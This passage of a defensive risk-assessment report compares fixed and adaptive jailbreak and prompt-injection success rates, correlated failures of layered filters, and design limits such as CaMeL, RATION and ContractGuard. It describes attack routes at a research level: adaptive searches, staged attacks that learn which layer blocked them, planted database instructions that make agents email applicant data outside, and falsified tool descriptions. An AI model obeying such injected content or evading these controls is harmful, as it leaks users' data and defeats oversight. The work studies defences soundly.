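In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker saw only the models' text replies. One group of attacks disguised each request in six standard ways, without feedback. Another was a search, up to three rounds deep, that revised its attempts based on the model's replies. Five AI judges reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed.

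The standard disguises had an ASR of 0.17% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, while the adaptive search reached 8.5% and 5.0%. Apart from RETA's, these are the smallest gaps so far in percentage points, but the ratios are large, at about 50 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and 140 to 1 for Fable 5.

Much of that ratio comes from counting the two rates differently. The rate for the disguises is the share of attempts that succeeded, with six attempts per request, while the rate for the search is the share of requests on which it succeeded, with several tries at each. The disguises produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8, so they succeeded on at most 80 requests, or 1.0%. On Fable 5, they succeeded on at most 0.2%. Comparing both methods by request is much more meaningful and still shows a large difference. The adaptive search's success rate was at least 8 times as high as that of the disguises on Opus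 4.8 and at least 23 times as high on Fable 5.

The gap also depends on which fixed attack the tester picks. Franco tried a third approach that rewrites each request once, without feedback, to make it more persuasive. Against Claude Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, this approach reached 7.6%, close to the adaptive search's 8.8%. Against Fable 5, it reached only 0.4%. A tester who compared the search with this approach would report a gap of about one percentage point for Fable 5.1 and nearly five for Fable 5.

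About half of the successful searches on the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, before the attacker had much chance to learn anything. This suggests that part of what looks like adaptation is just the effect of using newly written attacks. A vendor could therefore improve a fixed test fairly cheaply by having somebody write new attacks for each goal, without reference to the filter. These would reveal some of the weaknesses that an old collection misses, but the result would still be only a lower limit on the risk.

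An attacker who could choose the goal would have a much higher success rate than the averages. Against the search combined with the persuasive rewrites, Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts in psychological manipulation, its weakest subcategory. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% in the phishing and ransomware category, where the two Fable models almost never failed.

Another reason Franco's rates are lower limits is that the panel saw only attempts that a first automated scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes the scorer had missed. The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain than the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, because the attacker used a different language model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a company might add around the model, which could make attacks succeed less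 often.

### The results side by side

The next table combines these results. Each row gives the ASR with the control in place, or the ASR against the model itself if the row names no other control.

| Study | System tested | What the attacker had | Budget | Fixed ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | Replies, filter's scores and verdicts | 800 tries | 0% | 71% |
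| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with PromptGuard | Replies, filter's scores and verdicts | 800 tries | 26% | 94% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | Replies | 800 tries | 0% | 47% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign 70B | Replies | 800 tries | 5% | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B with MELON | Replies and the full design | 800 tries | 23% | 95% |
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Practice tasks on the same model | Not stated | 11% | 81% |
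| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, average over existing defences | Outcomes of earlier tries | Differs by attack | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B with RETA, average over attacks | Outcomes of earlier tries | Differs by attack | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Assistant with SkillSonar | Feedback from a judge | 3 rounds | 10.4–11.5% | 22.9% |
| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8 | Text replies | 3-round search | 0.17% | 8.5% |
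| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | Text replies | 3-round search | 0.04% | 5.0% |
| Franco | Claude Fable 5.1 (fixed attack: persuasive rewrite) | Text replies | 3-round search | 7.6% | 8.8% |

Six of the rows have a fixed ASR of 5% or less, as the email vendor's filter does. The adaptive ASRs in those rows range from 2.9% to 96%. A control with a low fixed ASR can therefore have almost any ASR under adaptive attack.

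The systems in the table were not chosen at random, so the rows don't show that an untested control has, for instance, a one-in-three chance of an adaptive ASR above 80%. Nasr et al. picked well-known defences that covered a range of techniques, and matched each with the attack most likely to beat it. They left out the class of defences that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any outside material, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. He et al. left out the same class, so the table omits some of the designs that might do best.

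Gaps in the literature may be larger than those of ordinary controls, because a team that breaks a famous defence can publish a paper, while a team that tries for a month and fails may have nothing to submit. Developers who publish a defence have the opposite incentive, since they want the adaptive ASR to be low and decide how hard to attack their own work. RETA and SkillSonar both come from papers of this kind and have small gaps. The developers need not have been dishonest, since adaptive attacks are expensive and a tight budget can also produce small gaps.

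The assumptions about attackers could also make the results overstate or understate the risk. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 tries, so an attacker wouldn't need vast computing power. The more generous assumption is that nobody notices or bans someone who makes 200 attempts. But the results may understate the risk in other ways. They expect that running several searches in parallel would have broken GPT-5 Mini far more often, and their human participants succeeded in scenarios where the search had failed.

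Nasr and colleagues, CAISI, and He and colleagues all used versions of AgentDojo, so any quirk of that benchmark affects most of the table. Their fixed attacks differ in strength, because Nasr and colleagues used one stock template while the others used the strongest of several attacks. A weaker fixed attack makes the gap look larger even if the adaptive attack is the same.

The table also doesn't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap. The lowest adaptive ASRs outside the developers' own tests are for Opus 4.8 and the two Fable models, all released in 2026, and most of the highest are for models from 2024 and 2025. But the newer models faced jailbreaks from a three-round search, while the older ones faced injections from a search with 800 tries or from expert red teamers. The lower rates probably reflect both better models and weaker attacks.

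An estimate based on the table should therefore start from the rows in which the attacker's access and budget resemble those of the expected attacker, not from an average of the last column. For the email filter, the closest rows are probably PIGuard and PromptGuard if outsiders can get a copy of the product, since an attacker could then see its scores. If they can't, and the company would notice repeated attempts, no row is a close match, and the adaptive ASR may be much lower than in those two.

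## Estimating the protection of several controls together

A company that doubts the vendor's filter may add another control, such as a second filter from a different vendor. People usually estimate the combined protection by multiplying the controls' probabilities of missing an attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the controls fail independently, this product is the probability that the attack succeeds. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would then miss 1% together.

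The product of the layers' failure rates shrinks quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the rate is 10%, the same as for one technique alone.

For two controls that receive the same input, the exact formula is

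joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. For two filters that each miss 10%, the joint rate is 1% if r is 0, 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint rate, to 1.9%.

A modest correlation between two filters' misses can also mean complete overlap if one filter is much better than the other. If one misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, the correlation r cannot exceed about 0.30. At that value, the weaker filter misses every attack that the stronger one misses.

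The rates in the formula must be miss rates, not attack success rates (ASRs). The email assistant resists 60% of the vendor's attacks without any filter, so adding a filter that flagged nothing would leave the ASR at 40%. Multiplying the ASRs measured with two such filters separately would give 16%, because it counts the assistant's own resistance twice. The true ASR with both filters on would still be 40%.

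### Limits without any assumption about dependence

Any attack that gets past both filters gets past each of them, so the joint miss rate cannot be higher than the lower of the two individual miss rates, p₁ and p₂. It also cannot be lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, the joint rate is between 0% and 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, which is near the optimistic end of that range.

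The vendor's filter missed 20 of the vendor's 400 emails. Suppose the buyer tries a second filter on the same emails and it misses 40. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of 2 emails that get past both filters, but the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 20. The buyer can find out by sending the 20 missed emails through the second filter. If 2 get through, the result matches the estimate, but it is only weak evidence that the filters fail independently, because the exact 95% interval for 2 in 20 runs from about 1% to 32%.

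Miss rates for each type of attack can narrow the limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give this upper limit for two intrusion detectors:

joint miss rate ≤ sum over types of (type's share of attacks × the lower of the two miss rates for that type)

Suppose the vendor's filter misses every email that uses one of the 20 techniques and catches all the others. Adding a second filter that misses 10% of the emails in each technique lowers the upper limit from 5% to 0.5%. But the limit stays at 5% if the second filter misses every email that uses the same technique.

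These limits apply only to the mix of attacks used to measure the miss rates. Even in the favourable case above, if an attacker sends only the technique that the vendor's filter always misses, 10% of the emails get past both filters, which is twenty times the 0.5% limit.

### Why controls miss the same attacks

Littlewood and Strigini drew on research into software reliability, where engineers had hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. Two versions that each failed once in a thousand uses would then fail together once in a million. In experiments, the failures were strongly correlated. Littlewood and Strigini call claims of independent failure "rarely (if ever) correct", but they report that systems combining several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions.

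Controls can fail together without having any component in common, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose neither filter ever misses the crudest 80% of attacks, and each misses half of the remaining 20%, independently of the other. Each filter has an overall miss rate of 10%, but both miss 5% of attacks. The general formula is

joint miss rate = Q₁Q₂ + covariance of the two filters' miss probabilities

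where Q₁ and Q₂ are the average miss rates, and the covariance measures how far the same attacks are hard for both filters. Here the product is 1% and the covariance adds 4 percentage points. If each filter did best on the attacks that were hardest for the other, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than independence predicts.

Some failures do have a common cause. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI guardrails, points out that layers fail together if they share training data, base models, definitions of what is forbidden, or infrastructure. Let γ be the probability of a condition that may disable every layer at once. If the layers fail independently at all other times, with miss rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then

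joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Suppose both email filters use the same software to extract text from attachments, and it cannot read the format used in 2% of attacks. If each filter misses 10% of the other attacks, the upper limit on their joint miss rate is 2.98%. With five such filters the limit is 2.001%, and adding more of them cannot bring it below 2%. A company that wants to show a joint miss rate of at most 1% would have to fix the shared software or replace it in one of the filters.

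The formula still assumes that the controls fail independently apart from the common cause, and differences in difficulty can make that assumption false. An attacker who discovers the unreadable format will also use it every time, so γ for that attacker is 100%.

### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often controls that check an AI agent's actions fail together. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which the controls should have blocked. The controls were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models that judged each action.

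| Pair | Miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplying gives a good estimate for the first pair, but its estimate for the two judges is almost five times too low. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the judges' misses.

Yang also converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, and both miss 5.5%, are equivalent to ln 0.055 / ln 0.1, or about 1.26 layers. By a strict count, any two of the four judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.1. Using judges from different vendors didn't help much, as an OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge were together equivalent to 1.26 layers.

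These results do not show that rules and judges fail independently. The intervals were wide, and no pair of rules and a judge passed Yang's main test for independence. On another team's collection, where every control missed most cases, the failures of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody adapted the actions to the controls, and Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

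Improving one control may not improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

A buyer also needs to know what counts as a catch. One judge often referred actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. A company with nobody to review the referrals should use the higher figure.

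### Seven safeguards under adaptive attack

When attackers adapt, "failing together" can mean three different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate them:

| Quantity | How to measure it | The question for two email filters |
|---|---|---|
| Same goals reachable | Attack each control separately, with inputs adapted to it | Can attackers achieve the same thefts past either filter? |
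| Same inputs missed | Send identical inputs to every control | Does the same email get past both? |
| Success against the assembled system | Attack all the controls at once | How often does a theft succeed with both filters on? |

The joint-miss formula gives the chance that both filters miss the same input. An attacker might be able to steal a file past either filter alone but need a different email for each, and each email might be caught by the other filter. A company needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed against the assembled system, and neither the joint-miss rate nor the success rates against the individual filters reliably predict that.

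Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards on two open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each search three times. Two automated attackers knew which safeguard they faced. One tried a median of 720 candidate inputs per request, the other only 24. These are the results on Vicuna, with the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered:

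| Safeguard | ASR, attacker with 720 candidates | ASR, attacker with 24 candidates | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Filter for anomalous text | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
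| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model that checks prompts and replies | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model was the only safeguard that helped much against the attacker with the larger budget, reducing the attack success rate by 71 percentage points. The other attacker, with a thirtieth of the budget, got past the guard in 19% of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that 81% of those attempts still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard reduced the success rate by 3 points. An attacker who could use both methods would have got past it in 21% of cases. Any estimate for a combination of controls that includes this guard therefore depends on which attacker the tester chose.

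To find out whether safeguards shared weaknesses, Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the stronger attack repeatedly with no safeguard. Any two runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The researchers then compared which requests succeeded against each safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.65. The highest exceeded 0.62 by only 0.026, less than the variation among the runs without safeguards. So the correlations do not show that any two safeguards share a particular weakness. Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others.

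The comparison on identical inputs needed a similar check. Four of the seven safeguards blocked few or none of 800 attack prompts, and some pairs had correlations near 1 because neither safeguard had any effect. A tester can detect this by running the same prompts through the unprotected model.

### Composed estimates and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared assembled systems with estimates made from separate tests. The composed estimate is the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against every member separately. It doesn't assume independence, so it should be better than multiplication. These results are also for Vicuna:

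| Safeguards in use | Composed estimate | Measured ASR | ASR of the strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal instructions | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

In all five rows, the measured ASR was higher than the composed estimate, and the difference was statistically significant. Multiplying the six ASRs behind the first row would have given 14%. The group of six did about 7 points better than its strongest member alone, but none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

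With the guard model included, the measured ASR was 2.3% and the composed estimate was 1.7%, too close to distinguish. On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, the six safeguards without the guard had a measured ASR of 6.3%, compared with a composed estimate of 1.3%. All seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts on Llama 2, but the guard alone reduced the ASR to 1.3%.

Chance in the attack search may explain a large part of the gaps that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. The composed estimate treats a request as safe if any one search happened to fail, so it tends to be too low even if the safeguards don't interact. For example, if two runs against the unprotected model each had an ASR of 74% and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on about 67% of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a composed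 estimate of 67% and a measured ASR of 74%, much like the pairs in the table.

The evidence for interaction is stronger for harmless prompts. When tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 prompts between them. The assembled system refused those 60 and 23 more. On a second set, it refused 398 of 400. A company would probably switch off some of the safeguards before it accepted that many refusals, so the ASR measured with all of them on is weak evidence of how well a usable product would resist attacks.

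The two models date from 2023 and are small and weak by current standards, and the tests covered only single-message jailbreaks. The percentages may therefore not apply to current commercial systems or to prompt injections. The flaw in composed estimates is more general, because it comes from combining separate searches that can each fail by chance. If two controls have not been tested together, it is safer to assume that the pair protects no better against adaptive attack than the stronger control alone.

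### What an extra control can still add

Correlation makes a second control less useful, but it rarely makes it useless. The reduction in the miss rate is

p₁ × (1 − share of the first control's misses that the second also misses)

Adding a second control reduces the miss rate whenever it catches anything that the first one misses. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, adding a filter reduces the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. This is far above the 1% expected if the two controls' misses were independent, but the filter still stops nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise get through.

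A buyer who already has one filter should look for a second that catches what the first one misses, even if other candidates have better overall scores. Suppose filter A misses 5% of attacks, filter B misses 6%, including all the attacks A misses, and filter C misses 10%, but none of the attacks A misses. A and B together miss 5% of attacks, while A and C together miss none. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that the two best intrusion detectors may not form the best pair.

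An extra control can also increase the effort an attack takes. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an attacker who must guess a separate password for each of several servers has to repeat the work every time, but one who finds a flaw that all the servers share needs hardly any extra effort.

Feedback makes several filters easier to beat, as it does a single filter, because an attacker who can tell which filter stopped an email can work on them one at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a layered pipeline against which conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time and a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time. Vendors should therefore avoid revealing which layer blocked an input.

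More failed attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attacker, if somebody reads the alerts. But a second filter adds its own false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of the company's 100,000 daily messages, the pair produces between 1,000 and 2,000 false alarms a day, depending on how many messages both wrongly flag. A company may benefit more from a control that doesn't have to recognise attacks, such as a limit on where the assistant can send files, than from a second filter.

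## Finding limits that hold whatever the attacker sends

Testing a filter or a hardened model can only set a lower limit on how bad the worst case is. An upper limit has to come from something that works the same way however the model responds to the attacker's text, and ordinary software can provide one. For example, if the company's mail server refuses to carry the assistant's messages to outside addresses, no email can make the assistant mail a file to an outsider. The company can rely on this without an adaptive test of the model, but it does need to check the server's settings and look for other ways the assistant could send files out.

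In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules outside the model that constrain what the system does. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by strictly separating commands from data, but language models make no such separation. ADS Group's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) reports that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the same way. The NCSC equates the possible impact of an injection with the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

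An assessor can find these limits by assuming that the attacker operates the assistant's tools directly, then listing the actions that the surrounding software would still block.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Part of the risk it bounds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | Likelihood of any harm that needs the tool | No remaining tool can do the same thing |
| Capping an amount or a count | Severity | The cap covers every route, and the attacker cannot raise or reset it |
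| Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data | Likelihood that an attacker adds an action | Everything the system treats as trusted really is |
| Checking each action against a fixed policy | Likelihood of the actions that the policy forbids | The policy covers the harmful actions, and every action goes through the check |

Removing a tool is the simplest such limit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that an agent without write permission cannot delete protected data by itself, even if somebody has planted a malicious instruction in it. But tools overlap, so if the company removes the email assistant's forwarding tool and still lets it send replies, the assistant can paste a file's contents into a reply.

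A policy check can fail in a similar way. A rule that lets the assistant send files only to addresses in the company's address book is useless if the assistant can add addresses to the book.

Caps have to apply to totals. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together they keep the service offline. The paper's system for controlling agents, also called RATION, can enforce a limit per action, such as $200 per transfer, and a limit on the total, such as three emails.

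Some of RATION's other thresholds are not caps in this sense. For example, it uses past tasks to set limits on the number of tool calls, but when an agent reaches a limit, the software asks it to reconsider and raises the limit by half. A limit of 10 calls would grow to about 76 after five such interruptions. The interruptions may well stop many attacks, but they don't bound the severity of one that persists.

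### A cap of 2,000 euros per incident

Suppose the company estimates how much it would lose if each file leaked individually. The mail server adds up these estimates as the assistant forwards files to outside addresses, and refuses any file that would take the total above 2,000 euros. The total resets only after an employee reviews what the assistant sent. If an incident is defined as everything that happens between two reviews, one incident can cost at most 2,000 euros. This limit holds even if the filter misses every attack and the assistant obeys every injected instruction, so it doesn't depend on the vendor's 1% or 95% figures.

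The cap does not affect how often incidents happen. Fifty incidents could still cost 100,000 euros, so the company also needs to estimate their frequency.

The cap also holds only if its assumptions are correct. The company has to guess what a leak would cost, whereas a cap on payments would be exact because the bank knows the amount of each transfer. A file valued at 500 euros might contain a customer list worth far more. The server has to count every route by which data can leave, including replies that quote a file, and the assistant must not be able to edit the estimates. Employees must also read the day's messages before approving them, because approval restarts the count and lets an attacker leak more.

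### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the design works and how it improves on his 2023 proposal.

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to forward the price list to the address in Maria's latest message. Under Willison's proposal, a privileged model receives only this request and plans the steps. A second, quarantined model reads Maria's message and extracts the address, but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the message, so an instruction hidden there cannot change the plan. The hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the price list then goes to the attacker even though every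 step follows the plan.

CaMeL closes this gap with conventional software. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the call and these records, then allows or denies the call. Because the address came from an email, the policy function might deny the call, or the system might ask the employee first.

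In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's branches runs, but cannot add a branch. If the employee asks only for a summary of the day's mail, the plan contains no forwarding step, and nothing in the mail can add one.

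The guarantee doesn't protect the values that go into a permitted action, so their safety depends on somebody writing good policies. Debenedetti and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain these policies. They also mention user fatigue, in which people who must approve too many requests start approving everything.

An attacker can also exploit the branches in an agent's plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. Their plans include routine branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to a malicious site without adding any step to the plan. Policies are little help here because the same click could log in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen.

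Nor does CaMeL hide how long its steps take. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), information can still leak through timing.

Finally, a system of several agents can be insecure even when each agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never followed it, but pasted the database's contents into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. In a larger test on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. No attack succeeded when agents had to pass untrusted values through a separate channel. The buyer of an email assistant should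 therefore ask whether the assistant passes text to other agents, and in what form.

### Proofs and exhaustive searches

Some researchers try to prove that a model's output won't change when an attacker alters the input, which they call certified robustness. Such a proof covers only a stated set of changes to the input. For an image classifier, the set might be all changes below a certain size to each pixel.

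*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) briefly describes RobustRAG, a method that provides such a limit for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. RobustRAG processes the passages in separate groups and combines the results, and its guarantee holds for a limited number of corrupted passages. As a simple illustration, suppose a system answers from each of nine documents separately and takes the majority answer, and seven of the nine give the correct one. An attacker who corrupts two of those seven leaves five correct votes, which is still a majority. Corrupting three leaves only four, which is not, so the guarantee no longer applies.

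A certificate that the email filter's verdict survives any change of three words would be of little use against an attacker who can rewrite the whole message. An assessor should compare the changes a certificate covers with those the expected attacker can make. If the attacker can make changes the certificate doesn't cover, it gives no upper limit on that attacker's success.

Shkolnikov's own system uses a proof for actions and a measured defence for text. Software outside the model labels each input according to the channel it arrived on, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request or a web page. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their labels. The software allows an action only if the inputs that control it have a high enough label, and ignores the content of the text. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 configurations of a finite model of these rules, found no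 violations, and extended the result to longer chains of inputs with a mathematical argument.

The software does not control what the model writes in its answers. For that, Shkolnikov used prompts that strip instructions out of untrusted text, and measured how well they worked:

| | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions (proved impossible) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Injected instructions resisted in the text (measured) | 94% | 87% |

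The adaptive figure for text comes from 30 scenarios and has a 95% interval from 70% to 95%, so the apparent decline could be due to chance. The result for actions depends on the proof, because twelve failed attempts alone would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 22%. The test still helps check that the software does what the proof assumes. Shkolnikov tested his own system and has invited others to attack it.

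The proof also covers only the system's actions, not the text it writes. In one of the failures, the model wrote a harmless haiku instead of a summary. But in a separate test with planted false facts, the system kept them out of its answers only 82% of the time. If an assistant's summary contains a false account number and an employee pays into that account, the employee has carried out the attack and the software had no action to block.

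*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) examines a system that hides dangerous tools from an agent unless the task needs them and the user has authorised them. The agent cannot call a hidden tool, even if it obeys every injected instruction. But the system relies on each tool's contract, which declares what the tool requires, what it does, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. An attacker who falsifies a contract can make the system show the agent a dangerous tool.

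Iyer and Suresh Babu's defence, ContractGuard, has three checks. It verifies who signed the contract, compares the contract with a trusted copy, and compares the tool's reported actions with those it declared. To test it, they reduced the attacker's choices to 256 combinations for each of eight dangerous tools, or 2,048 in total, and searched for any that worked. The worst-case success rate was 100% with no checks, the first check alone, or the first two, and zero with all three.

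An exhaustive search like this gives an upper limit only for the attacks on the list. It also exposed a flaw in an earlier version of ContractGuard that let an attacker delete the authorisation requirement while keeping a trusted signature.

The result holds only if the attacker cannot replace the trusted copy. Otherwise, ContractGuard will restore contracts to whatever the attacker chose, which defeats all three checks. The third check also happens only after a tool has run. If a tool secretly sends an email, ContractGuard can stop the agent from taking further steps based on that action, but cannot recall the email. Iyer and Suresh Babu recommend adding a safeguard that acts before the tool runs, such as human confirmation for irreversible actions.

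### Attacks on the assumptions

Du and colleagues tested RATION against attackers who knew how it worked and could learn from failed attempts. RATION's threat model treats tool descriptions, the texts that tell a model what each tool does, as trusted. Most of the successful adaptive attacks came through those descriptions. The researchers then added a safeguard that restores the original descriptions before a task runs, and ran the attacks again. The table gives attack success rates on simulated telecoms tasks:

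| Attack | No defence | RATION | RATION with descriptions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, written by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Adaptive, rewritten by a model | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Adaptive, automated search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The adaptive percentages are consistent with about 166 cases. If that is the sample size, 1.2% is two successes, and the exact 95% interval has an upper limit of about 4.3%. If the researchers only replayed the old attacks, the last column is also weak evidence of how the new safeguard would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

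The 12.0% and 15.7% still matter even though they fall outside the threat model, because companies often connect agents to tools from other suppliers, and Iyer and Suresh Babu point out that a supplier's description may be malicious. A company that writes all its own tool descriptions can reasonably use the last column. A company that installs other people's plug-ins should use the second-to-last column, unless it has blocked attacks through tool descriptions itself.

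The same assumption may explain why CaMeL was much less effective on one benchmark than on another. When Du and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 62.5% to 0.2%. On DTap, the broader benchmark that includes the telecoms tasks, it reduced the rate only from 38.7% to 28.4%. CaMeL's privileged model also trusts tool descriptions, so its guarantee does not cover attacks through them. This probably explains part of the difference, although adapting CaMeL to a new benchmark can also introduce faults.

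If a limit rules out some harm whenever its assumptions hold, the harm can happen only when at least one of them fails. This gives an upper limit on its likelihood:

chance of the harm ≤ sum of the chances that each assumption fails

Suppose the mail server's block on outside addresses depends on three assumptions: its settings are correct, the assistant has no other way to send data out, and nobody has taken over the server. If each has at most a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of a leak through the assistant is at most 3% a year. These percentages are invented. Real ones would come from audits and past failures rather than from attacks on the model, and they may be rough. But a company can investigate each assumption separately, and a cleverly worded email doesn't change any of them.

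### What strict limits cost in completed tasks

The main objection to strict limits is that they remove much of what makes an agent useful. Researchers who propose such limits partly accept this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper in which 11 of them say their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

CaMeL's cost varies greatly with the kind of work. In the tests by Du and colleagues, these were the shares of harmless tasks completed:

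| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 80.7% | 68.7% |
| AgentDojo | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| AgentDyn | 68.3% | 0% |

AgentDyn's open-ended tasks require the agent to change its plans as it learns more, but CaMeL has to plan before it has read anything. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another run on AgentDojo, in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%). Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL for agents that use a screen kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

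CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models get better at planning. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on 112 tasks from a benchmark in which several agents work together. It reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had to give the models full descriptions of what each tool returns, because a model that plans in advance cannot look at the output first. A company that skipped this work would probably see a larger drop in completed tasks.

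Better planning cannot help when the untrusted text determines the task. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever Maria's email asks, no model can write the plan without reading the email. More flexible systems can handle such requests but give up some protection. For example, RATION completed 80.4% of harmless tasks on DTap, almost as many as with no defence, but 16.5% of fixed attacks still succeeded.

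A company can avoid much of this trade-off by putting strict limits only on actions that could do serious damage. The email assistant could summarise messages and draft replies for employees to check without restriction, and the 2,000-euro cap would apply only when it forwards files to outsiders. To estimate the disruption before introducing the cap, the company can count how many legitimate messages in last month's logs it would have held up.

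## Calculating a range for the residual risk

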